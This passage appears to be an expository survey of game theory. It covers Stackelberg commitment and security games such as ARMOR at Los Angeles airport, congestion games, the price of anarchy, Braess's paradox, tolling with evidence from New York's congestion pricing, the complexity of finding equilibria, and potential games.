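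In other games, such as the traveller's dilemma, both players gain when one commits first. Two travellers separately claim compensation for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim, plus a small bonus for the traveller who made it and minus a penalty for the other. In the only Nash equilibrium, both claim the minimum. Leonardos and Melolidakis find that the best commitment gives both travellers the same payoff, and that the outcome is close to the efficient one and to how people behave in experiments.

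### When the follower is indifferent

At the leader's optimum in Conitzer's game, where p = ½, the follower expects 0.5 from either action, but the leader expects 2.5 if the follower plays Right and 0.5 if the follower plays Left. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent follower chooses the action that is best for the leader, and in a weak one, the action that is worst. Under the weak rule, this game has no best commitment, because the leader can approach 2.5 but never reach it.

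Most researchers use the strong rule. They often justify it with von Stengel and Zamir's finding that, in almost all games, the leader can get arbitrarily close to the strong payoff by adjusting the mixture slightly, even if the follower breaks ties against the leader. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, point out that this finding justifies the payoff but not the recommended strategy. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. They prove that, for almost every pair of payoff tables, the optimal commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

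As long as the follower keeps to one response, the leader's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities the leader assigns to its actions, so it peaks at a corner of the region where that response is best for the follower. Each corner is either a pure strategy or a mixture that leaves the follower indifferent between responses. Those responses would be equally good for the leader only by coincidence.

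The loss is usually not trivial either. If the leader's payoffs are uniform random numbers between −W and W, the probability that the optimum is a mixture with a gap of at most Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W.

A leader can protect itself against a follower who might choose any action whose payoff is within δ of the best. In Conitzer's game, the leader can set the probability of Up just below (1 − δ)/2, which makes Right better for the follower by more than δ. The leader then earns about 2.5 − δ/2. Protection against errors of up to 0.2 therefore lowers the leader's payoff by about 0.1, while an unprotected leader could lose 2. How large δ should be depends on how well followers understand their own payoffs, which the payoff table does not show.

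### Guarding targets

Much of the applied work on Stackelberg games concerns security. In a security game, a defender spreads a few guards or patrols over many targets, and an attacker who knows the odds of meeting a guard chooses where to strike.

Suppose that one guard protects two targets. A successful attack gains the attacker 4 at the first target and 2 at the second, and the defender loses the same amount. An attack on a guarded target fails, and neither side gains or loses anything. If the guard covers the first target with probability c and the second otherwise, the attacker expects 4(1 − c) from attacking the first and 2c from attacking the second. The defender minimizes the larger of these by making them equal, at c = 2/3, which gives an expected loss of 4/3. If the guard always covered the first target, the attacker would strike the second and the defender would lose 2. Choosing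 with a fair coin would also give an expected loss of 2, because the attacker would strike the first target.

The coverage is proportional to the targets' values in this example, but not in general. If we add a third target worth 1, the defender should leave it unguarded. The attacker expects 4/3 from either of the other two, so he has no reason to attack the third. Dividing the guard's time in proportion to value would cover the first target only four times in seven and raise the expected loss to about 1.7.

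This game is zero-sum, so the defender would do just as well in the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. Commitment helps when the two sides value the targets differently. Suppose the attacker still values them at 4 and 2, but the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either. In the simultaneous-move game, the guard covers the first target with probability 2/3, the attacker strikes each target half the time, and the defender loses 1/2 on average. A defender who commits can cover the first target slightly less than 2/3 of the time, so that the attacker strictly prefers to strike there. The expected loss then falls to about 1/3.

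The defender's coverage is almost the same in both versions. Conitzer, Dmytro Korzhyk and others proved a general result of this kind in 2011. In security games where a guard who can protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of it, every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for the defender. A defender who is unsure whether the attacker has been watching can therefore often use the same plan either way.

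Realistic security games are too large to write out as tables. There are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 guards at 100 targets. When each guard protects one target at a time, the best commitment is again easy to compute, because the calculation can use the probability that each target is covered instead of listing every placement.

### What the deployed systems have shown

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a Stackelberg model called ARMOR since August 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport and to route dog patrols through its eight terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the design. ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, computes the best mixed strategy for the police, and draws schedules from it. Officers can override a schedule when local conditions require it.

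Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, assembled the evidence on whether ARMOR works. In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a higher expected payoff than six teams on a uniformly random one. This comparison assumes that attackers have the payoffs in the model and respond optimally, so it shows how much ARMOR's schedule can gain if the model is right.

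They also quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack, which left the strategy unchanged with one or three checkpoints and altered it slightly with two. Changing the tie-breaking rule made little difference to the payoff, although Bulinski and colleagues later proved that sensitivity to this rule is typical. Perhaps the airport game is close enough to zero-sum that targets equally attractive to the attacker would cause the police about equal losses.

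In laboratory tests, volunteers played the attacker for real money in a game about pirates guarding treasure, with a structure based on the terminals. Some saw the defender's strategy perfectly, some imperfectly and some not at all. ARMOR's strategy did better than uniform randomisation in every condition, often by a wide margin, although volunteers reading a payoff table may not behave like terrorists.

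The record from the airport itself is harder to interpret. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive, and there is no comparable figure for a month without ARMOR. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, kept it in one place and followed a fixed sequence that an observer could learn. Afterwards they moved checkpoints during the day, but a larger budget also let them run several at once, so a before-and-after comparison could not separate ARMOR's effect from that of the extra money. The most important benefit may be deterrence, but nobody can count the attacks that people decided not to attempt. Two of the evaluators, Milind Tambe and Craig Western, had also worked on the original system.

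Other agencies have adopted similar models. Bulinski and colleagues list PROTECT, which plans US Coast Guard patrols, and PAWS, which plans patrols against poachers, along with systems for air marshals and fare inspectors. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) reports that security games have helped protect 2,500 square kilometres of conservation land and guide the screening of more than 800 million US air passengers a year. These figures show how widely the models are used but don't measure whether poaching or attacks fell.

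Outside researchers have no access to most of the values that agencies assign to their targets, so they often test algorithms on random payoffs instead. Krever and colleagues show that this makes the leader's problem look far too easy. If all payoffs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the leader has n actions, the best pure commitment earns 1 − 1/(n + 1) on average, or 0.99 with 99 actions. The follower hardly matters, because its response to each action depends only on its own payoffs. Each action therefore gives the leader an independent random payoff, and the leader picks the best of n.

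*GUARD* builds more realistic test games from public data. Its poaching games use 3,183 recorded positions of six elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, and its infrastructure games use census data and 23,607 mapped features, such as power stations and clinics, in and around New York City. The targets therefore have plausible locations and values, but the attackers' preferences are still assumed.

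### Setting prices

The other main use of Stackelberg models is pricing. A network or energy operator sets a price, anticipating how much customers will use once they see it. The leader usually commits to a definite price and has no need to randomise.

Suppose an electricity company pays 30 cents per kilowatt-hour for power in the evening and 10 cents at night. A household that charges its car in the evening can move some of that use to the night, but moving s kilowatt-hours causes inconvenience worth s² cents. If the company offers a night discount of d cents per kilowatt-hour, the household gains ds − s², so it moves s = d/2. The company saves 20 cents on each kilowatt-hour moved and gives back d, so it gains (20 − d) × d/2 in total. This gain is highest at d = 10, when the household moves 5 kilowatt-hours, the company gains 50 cents and the household gains 25.

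A discount of 20 cents would lead the household to move 10 kilowatt-hours and raise the total gain from 75 cents to 100, but the household would receive all of it. A profit-seeking leader therefore moves less demand than would maximise the total gain, whereas a public operator that wanted to maximise social welfare would pass on the whole saving. The order of moves is the same in both cases, but the leader's payoff differs.

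Commitment matters here too, because the company would save money by cancelling the discount once the car has charged overnight. A household that expected this would charge in the evening instead. A published tariff or a contract prevents the problem.

With many customers, one customer's use may affect the others, as when everybody downloads at the same hour. The followers then play a game among themselves, and the leader has to predict its equilibrium. Road tolls work this way, with drivers as the followers. *Leadership in singleton congestion games* examines a leader and many followers who each choose one shared resource. In general, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a roughly optimal commitment for the leader unless P = NP. If everyone has access to the same resources and costs change in only one direction as use grows, an optimal commitment can be computed efficiently, however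 the followers break ties.

Some markets also have more than one leader. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2019), in *Be a Leader or Become a Follower*, give the examples of premium users on a network and a cartel of firms that sets prices. They model leaders who decide in turn whether to join a shared commitment or drop out and act as followers, and prove that there is always a commitment from which no leader wants to drop out.

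### What happens if the follower sees poorly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of misreading the leader's move removes the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the claim with the payoffs below, which resemble those of two firms choosing output. The leader's payoff again comes first.

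| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower wants to match the leader. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader plays S and gets 4.80. If the players choose at the same time, C is always better for the leader, so both play C and the leader gets 3.20.

Now suppose that the follower receives a signal that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it treats a signal of C as an error and still plays S. But if the signal doesn't affect the follower's choice, the leader does better by switching to C, for a payoff of 6.40. S therefore cannot be part of a pure-strategy equilibrium, and the only one left is for both to play C.

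van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the argument depends on ignoring mixed strategies. With 1 per cent noise, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to be an error or a true report, so the follower has reason to take it seriously, and responds with S only about 49 per cent of the time. This is enough to discourage the leader from playing C more often. The leader averages about 4.78, nearly as much as with perfect observation.

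Huck and Müller had 120 economics students play the game in Berlin, 40 at each of three noise levels. Each student kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders played S.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 per cent | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
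| 10 per cent | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

Bagwell's prediction looked plausible in the first round with 10 per cent noise, but leaders chose S more often as they gained experience. With 1 per cent noise, almost all of them chose S by the end. Huck and Müller suspect that boredom explains the decline in the group without noise, where some leaders changed a successful strategy for no obvious reason. The results support van Damme and Hurkens, at least for players who can practise.

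The follower may also have to pay to observe the leader's move. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games even a small observation cost brings payoffs back to what they would be if the follower could not observe the move at all. A follower who is sure what the leader has done will not pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep to the plan. But this result depends on the details of the cost. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower in a contest choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

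These results are less of a concern for a security planner, because the best commitment is often also a Nash strategy. They matter more in pricing and market competition, where a leader's plan may make sense only if the other side sees it.

### Followers who do not respond as the model assumes

Human followers make mistakes, and a leader who knows what kind can exploit them. Taylor and colleagues report that in the pirate experiments, strategies designed around people's weaknesses did even better than ARMOR's against some players. If the defender relies on the logit model, the gain depends on how well the fitted model describes the next attacker.

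Followers may also dislike risk. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies players who care about more than their average payoff when weather, animal movements or other outside events make it uncertain. One measure in the paper values an uncertain payoff X at

−(1/θ) × log E[exp(−θX)],

where E is the average over outside events and a larger θ means more aversion to risk. At θ = 1, an even chance of 4 or nothing is worth about 0.68, although it averages 2.

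A risk-averse poacher can hunt at a site that yields 4 in dry weather and nothing in wet weather, or at one that yields the reverse. Either site alone is worth 0.68 to the poacher, but dividing effort equally between them yields 2 in any weather and is therefore worth 2. The follower strictly prefers a mixture, which never happens in the standard model, so solving one linear program per follower action no longer works. Sinha proves that even finding an approximately optimal commitment is NP-hard and offers a gradient method for practical use.

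Sinha also ran the model on the Lobéké elephant data. More risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, which changed the defender's best patrols. Planning for the attackers' attitude to risk could give the defender a higher payoff than assuming they were indifferent to it. The experiment used real elephant movements but simulated poachers, so it gives no evidence about how risk-averse actual poachers are.

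A defender who faces attackers repeatedly can learn from experience instead of settling on one model at the start. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one strikes to change every round, even in the way that is worst for the defender. They measure regret, which is how much more the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned over T rounds than the defender did. Their method keeps expected regret to the order of √T, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in general. Average regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so 100 times as many rounds cut it to about a tenth.

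The guarantee holds even if the defender sees only the total result of each round's attacks and not who carried them out, because the method estimates the payoffs of all candidate strategies from a small set of basic ones. But Chen and colleagues assume that the defender knows what each type of attacker wants, and that every attacker observes the current odds and responds to them exactly.

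## Congestion games: costs that depend on how many use a resource

In a congestion game, each player picks one or more resources, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. Players choose without seeing one another's choices, and the usual solution concept is Nash equilibrium. For example, when a city sets a road toll, drivers respond to the toll and to one another, and their choice of routes under that toll is a congestion game. The model also fits computers that route data through a network and users who choose among servers.

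### Rosenthal's model and proof

Rosenthal introduced congestion games in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (1973) and proved that each has at least one equilibrium in pure strategies. His companion paper, *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers* (1973), gives the proof for road networks.

If x players use resource k, each incurs a cost cₖ(x). A strategy is a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and a player's total cost is the sum of the costs of those resources.

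In one of Rosenthal's examples, two drivers set out from the same place for different destinations. Each can start on the north or south road, and either road takes x² minutes when x drivers use it. The rest of the journey takes no time, except that driver 2 needs one more minute after taking the south road.

| Driver 1 takes | Driver 2 takes | Driver 1's minutes | Driver 2's minutes | Rosenthal's sum Φ |
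|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | South | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| South | North | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| North | North | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| South | South | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The first two rows are equilibria. To calculate the last column, take each resource and add its cost with one user, its cost with two users, and so on up to the current number of users. Then add the results for all resources:

Φ = Σ [cₖ(1) + cₖ(2) + … + cₖ(xₖ)].

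If both drivers take the north road, for example, Φ is 1 + 4 = 5.

Suppose a player leaves a resource that has x users. The sum loses its last term for that resource, c(x), which was the player's cost there. If the player joins a resource that had y users, the sum gains c(y + 1), which is the player's cost at the new resource. Resources that the player uses both before and after the switch keep the same number of users. Φ therefore changes by exactly the change in the player's cost. When driver 2 moves from south to north in the first row, that driver's time rises from 2 to 4 minutes and Φ rises from 3 to 5.

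There are finitely many ways to assign players to resources, so at least one has the lowest Φ. No player can save anything by switching from that assignment, because the switch would lower Φ further. The assignment is therefore a pure equilibrium. The argument never assumes that costs rise with use, so it also covers resources that become cheaper when more people share them. (Φ is a potential function, and the next class of games includes every game that has one.)

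Φ differs from the players' total cost. Two drivers on the north road spend 8 minutes between them, but the road contributes only 5 to Φ. The drivers' total time can therefore be longer than necessary even at an equilibrium that minimises Φ. An equilibrium also need not minimise Φ, as the first row of the table shows.

Planners often treat traffic as a fluid that can divide in any proportion, but Rosenthal warns that this can badly misstate the load on a particular road. Suppose six drivers are going from one place to six different destinations. Each can take a private direct road, which costs 40x² for a flow of x, or a shared road, which costs 7 plus its flow. In the fluid version, each driver sends half a car on each route, and both routes cost 10. But a whole car on a direct road would cost 40, so in the actual equilibrium all six drivers take the shared road at a cost of 13 each. The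 shared road therefore carries twice the traffic that the fluid model predicts.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A ratio of 1 means that selfish choices don't raise the total cost above this minimum. *An Algorithmic Game Theory Primer* (Roughgarden, 2008) illustrates the ratio with an example named after the economist Arthur Pigou.

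Many drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, choose between two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so in equilibrium everybody takes it and the average journey lasts an hour. If a fraction x took it, the average would be x² + (1 − x) hours, which is lowest at x = ½. Half the drivers would then take an hour and the other half 30 minutes, for an average of ¾ of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3.

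Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on that road. The roads from Start to B and from A to End always take 45 minutes each. In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

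Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. The road from Start to A never takes more than 40 minutes, so it is faster than the 45-minute road from Start to B. From A, taking the shortcut and then the road from B to End also takes at most 40 minutes, which is faster than the direct 45-minute road. All 4,000 drivers therefore go from Start to A to B to End, and each takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Anyone who returned to an old route would take 85.

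The shortcut helps if only some drivers use it. A planner who controlled all the drivers would send 500 of them through it and cut the average journey to about 64.7 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore about 1.24.

Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in any road network with many tiny users and linear costs of the form c(x) = ax + b, where a and b are not negative. Pigou's two roads are therefore as bad as it gets. To see why, let x be the equilibrium load on a road and y its load in the best assignment. In equilibrium, every driver is on the quickest route at current travel times. If those times stayed fixed while everybody moved to the best assignment, the total could not fall. So

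Σ x·c(x) ≤ Σ y·c(x).

On each road, y·c(x) exceeds y·c(y) by a·y(x − y). The product y(x − y) is at most x²/4, so the excess is at most a quarter of x·c(x). Summing over all roads shows that the equilibrium total is at most the best total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. The equilibrium total is therefore at most 4/3 of the best total.

When each player is a noticeable share of the load, the bound for linear costs rises to 5/2, because a player considering a switch must count the congestion the switch would add. A game with three players and six servers can reach this bound. Each player owns a main server and a backup, and the delay on any server equals its number of users. A player can use its own two servers, or the main servers of both other players plus the next player's backup. If all three use their own, each has a total delay of 2. If all three use the others' servers, every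 main server has two users and every backup has one, so each player's delay is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A player who switched back would be the third user of its main server and the second user of its backup, for a delay of 3 + 2 = 5. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium with 2.5 times the lowest possible delay.

Costs that rise more steeply can produce much larger losses. If Pigou's narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, the ratio is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent increases. Roughgarden reports that, for a given family of cost functions and many tiny users, a two-road network of this kind already produces the worst ratio of any network, however complicated.

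The theory supports the common practice of installing spare capacity in data networks. In a standard queueing model, a link with capacity u and flow f has a delay of 1/(u − f). If at least a fraction β of every link's capacity stays unused in equilibrium, the price of anarchy is at most ½(1 + 1/√β). This bound is about 2.1 with 10 per cent spare capacity and 1.5 with 25 per cent.

The number also depends on what the modeller counts as social cost. In load balancing, where users choose machines for their jobs, the operator may care most about when the last machine finishes. *Nash Equilibria, the Price of Anarchy and the Fully Mixed Nash Equilibrium Conjecture* (Gairing, Lücking and colleagues) gives a bound of 2 − 2/(m + 1) under this measure for pure equilibria on m identical machines. Suppose two machines face jobs of lengths 2, 2, 1 and 1. If both long jobs are on one machine and both short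 jobs are on the other, the last machine finishes at time 4. Neither long job's owner gains by moving, because the other machine would then also finish at 4. Putting one long and one short job on each machine would finish everything at 3, so the ratio is 4/3, which equals the bound for two machines.

If each user's cost falls as more players use a resource, players can get stuck sharing a needlessly expensive one. Suppose ten firms can each use a data line that costs $9 million or one that costs $1 million, and the users of each line split its cost equally. If all ten are on the expensive line, each pays $0.9 million. A firm that switched alone would pay $1 million, so nobody moves and the firms spend nine times as much as necessary. All ten using the cheap line is also an equilibrium, so an operator may only need to help them switch together.

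### Tolls that account for congestion

A driver who joins a busy road counts their own delay but ignores the delay they cause to others. When x drivers use a road, their total cost is x·c(x), and one more small unit of traffic raises it by

c(x) + x·c′(x),

where c′(x) is the rate at which the cost per driver rises. The driver already bears the first term. A toll equal to the second term, measured at the best traffic level, makes the driver bear the full cost.

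On Pigou's narrow road, c′(x) is 1 and the best x is ½, so the toll is worth half an hour of a driver's time. With half the drivers on it, the narrow road takes half an hour, and adding the toll makes it equivalent to the one-hour trip on the wide road. Nobody wants to switch, and the average journey time falls to ¾ of an hour.

But the toll alone leaves no driver better off. Each driver's cost is 1 both before and after the toll, and the gain of ¼ is exactly the revenue collected, so whether drivers benefit depends on how the city uses that money.

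In Braess's network, the right toll is worth 22.5 minutes on each of the two roads whose travel times vary. When 500 drivers use the shortcut, all three routes take 90 minutes, counting tolls as time.

A similar rule works for discrete players. The toll on a resource with x users is (x − 1) × [c(x) − c(x − 1)], the extra cost that one of them imposes on the rest. Adding these tolls to the costs makes Rosenthal's sum Φ equal to the total cost before tolls, so the assignment with the lowest total cost is an equilibrium. But a worse equilibrium may also remain. In the two-driver example, each road has one driver in both equilibria, so nobody pays a toll and the drivers have no new reason to leave the worse one.

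### The evidence from New York

In January 2025, New York became the first American city to charge vehicles for entering its centre. Drivers of private cars pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays, or between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. at weekends. The charge is 75 per cent lower at night.

*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of New York's toll with anonymised Google Maps data. It used data from other large American cities to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the toll, a method called generalised synthetic control. Simply comparing speeds before and after the toll would be misleading, because traffic also changes with the season and the economy.

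They estimate that the toll raised average speeds inside the zone by 11 per cent. The effect was 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that, perhaps because some people started driving again when they learned the roads were faster. The first version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), covered only the first two months and reported 15 per cent.

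Before the toll began, most economists surveyed were uncertain whether traffic would increase on roads just outside the zone. Cook and colleagues ranked roads outside the zone by the share of their drivers who had also driven inside it before the toll. Speeds rose by 6.4 per cent on roads where that share was at least 80 per cent, such as the approaches through the Lincoln and Holland tunnels. Where it was below 20 per cent, speeds on highways and main roads still rose by 1 to 1.5 per cent. A separate study, *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, found that passenger vehicle traffic near the zone's boundary fell by roughly 21 per cent, with little sign that it moved to adjacent areas.

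Small reductions in traffic can produce large gains in speed on roads that are close to capacity. In the first version of their study, Cook and colleagues found that traffic density fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speed rose by over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge. Before the reduction, each extra car had slowed traffic much more on the bridge than in the tunnel.

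Most of the benefit of New York's congestion pricing went to drivers who did not pay the toll. Draft slides titled *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* estimate the daily effect on private drivers, valuing an hour of their time at $40. Drivers on 274,000 priced trips saved 12,780 hours, but their tolls exceeded the value of that time by $1.7 million. Drivers on 27.3 million unpriced trips gained $3.6 million. As in Pigou's example, drivers who pay the toll may be no better off before the city spends the revenue.

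Other measures are less consistent. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that weekday entries between March and mid-September 2026 were 3.4 per cent lower than a year earlier. State figures show that speeds in the zone rose by 4 per cent in 2025, but the city's indicator based on yellow taxis fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its open records. The speed figures compare different periods, so they can fall even if the toll made traffic faster than it would otherwise have been. They also cover different vehicles and hours.

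New York's experience supports the theory's claims that charging for a congested resource reduces its use and that the remaining users then delay one another less. It does not show that drivers reached an equilibrium, and it provides no estimate of the price of anarchy. The toll also differs from the one the theory recommends: it is nearly flat, covers entry to one area, and was set by political compromise. The basic model fixes the number of trips and lets drivers choose only their routes, whereas many New Yorkers could take the subway or stay at home.

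Taxis and ride-hailing cars pay only $0.75 and $1.50 per trip. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this makes the scheme relatively ineffective, because private cars are a minority of the traffic inside the zone. The latest entry counts from SparkyData are consistent with this argument, with weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans down 7 per cent over the year and entries by taxis and ride-hailing cars up 2 per cent.

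### Finding an equilibrium

Rosenthal's proof suggests that players can reach an equilibrium by taking turns switching to their best responses. Each improving switch lowers Φ, and there are finitely many assignments, so the process must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.

However, players who keep switching to better options may take an extremely long time to reach an equilibrium. Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar showed in 2004 that some networks with n players have starting points from which the number of switches grows exponentially with n, whatever order the players move in. They also proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in general. PLS is the class of problems where the goal is to find a solution that no small change can improve, and a computer can check each candidate quickly. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every problem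 in the class.

Finding an equilibrium becomes easy in a network where all n players have the same origin and destination and costs rise with use. We can replace each road with n parallel lanes that hold one driver each and cost c(1), c(2), ..., c(n). The lowest-cost way to send n drivers through this network fills each road's lowest-cost lanes first, so its total cost equals Φ. Standard minimum-cost flow algorithms find this routing in polynomial time, and it is an equilibrium. Best responses can still take exponentially long in the same network, so a central computer may find an equilibrium that the drivers would not reach in any reasonable time. Without network structure, the problem is still PLS-complete even when all players have the same options.

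Finding the assignment with the lowest total cost is a different problem and can be harder. Meyers and Schulz (2008) show in *The Complexity of Welfare Maximization in Congestion Games* that it is NP-hard if costs can rise in arbitrary steps, even when all drivers share an origin and destination. With a shared origin and destination, the problem becomes easy if each additional user of a road adds at least as much to the total cost as the one before. When drivers have different origins and destinations, this condition does not make the problem easy, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total cost within any fixed multiple of the minimum unless P = NP.

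Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding any Nash equilibrium of a congestion game, pure or mixed, is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, the class of problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS. The problem is therefore probably easier than finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, but a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved that the problem remains complete for this class in road networks where each road's cost is proportional to its number of users.

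These results concern exact equilibria in the worst case. Suppose there are n players and m resources, all costs lie between 0 and 1, and players ignore any saving smaller than ε. Φ starts at no more than mn and falls by at least ε with each switch, so the process stops after at most mn/ε switches. With 100 players, 50 resources and ε = 0.1, that is at most 50,000 switches. The worst cases also depend on precise costs. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) shows that after small random changes to the costs, players who switch only for a large enough percentage saving can be expected to reach an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

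The order of moves matters in load balancing too. On identical machines, best responses in a bad order can take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium. Gairing and colleagues report that always moving the largest job whose owner wants to switch leads to an equilibrium in at most one move per job. A scheduler can also build an equilibrium from scratch by placing jobs from largest to smallest, each on the machine where it will finish earliest.

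### Players who differ in size or cost

Rosenthal's proof requires every user of a resource to add the same congestion and incur the same cost. Real users often differ. A lorry takes up more road than a car, and a delay matters more to a surgeon than to a tourist.

In *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, Milchtaich (1996) studied games in which each player picks a single resource and dislikes crowding, but players may value the resources differently. These games always have a pure equilibrium, although they generally have no potential function. Best responses can cycle, even with three players and three resources. However, some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium from any starting point, so players who move one at a time in random order reach one with probability 1.

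These single-resource games also have a pure equilibrium when players have different weights but the same cost functions. If both weights and cost functions differ between players, a game may have no pure equilibrium. In Milchtaich's example, three players with weights 1, 2 and 3 each choose between a popular resource and a fallback. The first player wants the popular resource only if the third is not using it, the second only if the first is not, and the third only if the second is not. If the third player uses it, the first stays away, so the second joins and the third wants to leave. If the third player does not use it, the first joins, so the second stays away and the third wants to come back.

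When players choose whole routes, weights alone can rule out a pure equilibrium. Gairing and colleagues report that some weighted network games have none, even if all players share an origin and destination. If costs are linear, a pure equilibrium always exists. For weighted congestion games in general, deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

A player who controls several units can cause it too. In one of Rosenthal's examples, a dispatcher routes two taxis through a small network to minimise their combined cost, while a third driver minimises his or her own cost. If both taxis start on the second road, the driver prefers the first. The dispatcher then splits the taxis, the driver moves to the second road, and the dispatcher sends both taxis back there. The proof fails because the dispatcher counts the delay that one taxi causes the other, which Φ omits. Delivery fleet operators and large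 cloud customers also control many units, so a modeller should not treat each of their vehicles or jobs as a separate player.

### When information makes drivers worse off

Drivers may also differ in which routes they know about. Suppose that in Braess's network only the k users of a navigation app know about the shortcut. They all take it, and the remaining drivers split evenly between the two old routes. App users then need 40 + k/100 minutes, and everyone else needs 65 + k/200 minutes.

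| App users | Their journey (minutes) | Everyone else's journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – |

With 1,000 users, the app helps those who have it but slows other drivers. Beyond 2,500 users, even those with the app are worse off than if nobody had it. No user would benefit from deleting it alone, because drivers without the app are slower still.

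Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar call this the informational Braess paradox, and worked out which networks are immune to it when roads are two-way and there is a single origin and destination. A network is immune if telling a group of drivers about more routes can never hurt that group, whatever the travel times. This holds exactly when the network is a chain of one or more sections, and every route through a section has a road that no other route through that section uses. Braess's network does not meet this condition because, with a two-way shortcut, the route from Start through A and B to End shares each of its three roads with some other route.

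## Potential games: individual gains that follow one function

Rosenthal's sum Φ is useful because it changes by exactly as much as the cost of any player who switches alone. Many games that have nothing to do with roads or servers also have such a function. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley called them potential games in a 1996 paper that proved most of their basic properties. (Coalitional games have a potential too, but it is a different kind of function.)

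A game has an exact potential if there is a function Φ of everybody's strategies such that, whenever one player switches and the others stay put,

change in that player's payoff = change in Φ.

The original well game has a potential function, Φ, which can be set to 0 when both farmers pump lightly. Ana gains 2 if she switches to heavy pumping, so Φ rises to 2. If Ben then switches too, he loses 2, so Φ returns to 0. Φ must have the same value when both pump heavily regardless of who switches first, and it does.

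| Φ in the well game | Ben pumps lightly | Ben pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana pumps lightly** | 0 | 2 |
| **Ana pumps heavily** | 2 | 0 |

The two pure equilibria are the outcomes with the highest Φ. Only differences in Φ matter, so adding 100 to every cell would not change the equilibria.

Ana's profit is always Φ plus an amount that depends only on Ben's choice: 6 if he pumps lightly and 1 if he pumps heavily. The UC Santa Barbara lecture notes *Congestion and Potential Games* describe a potential game as an identical-interest game "in disguise". Each player chooses as if everyone received the same payoff Φ. The extra amounts don't affect anyone's choice, but they can greatly affect how well off the players are.

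### Weaker kinds of potential

In a weighted potential game, a player's gain equals the change in Φ multiplied by a positive number fixed for that player. If Ben's profits were recorded in a currency worth a tenth as much as Ana's, his weight would be 10 times hers.

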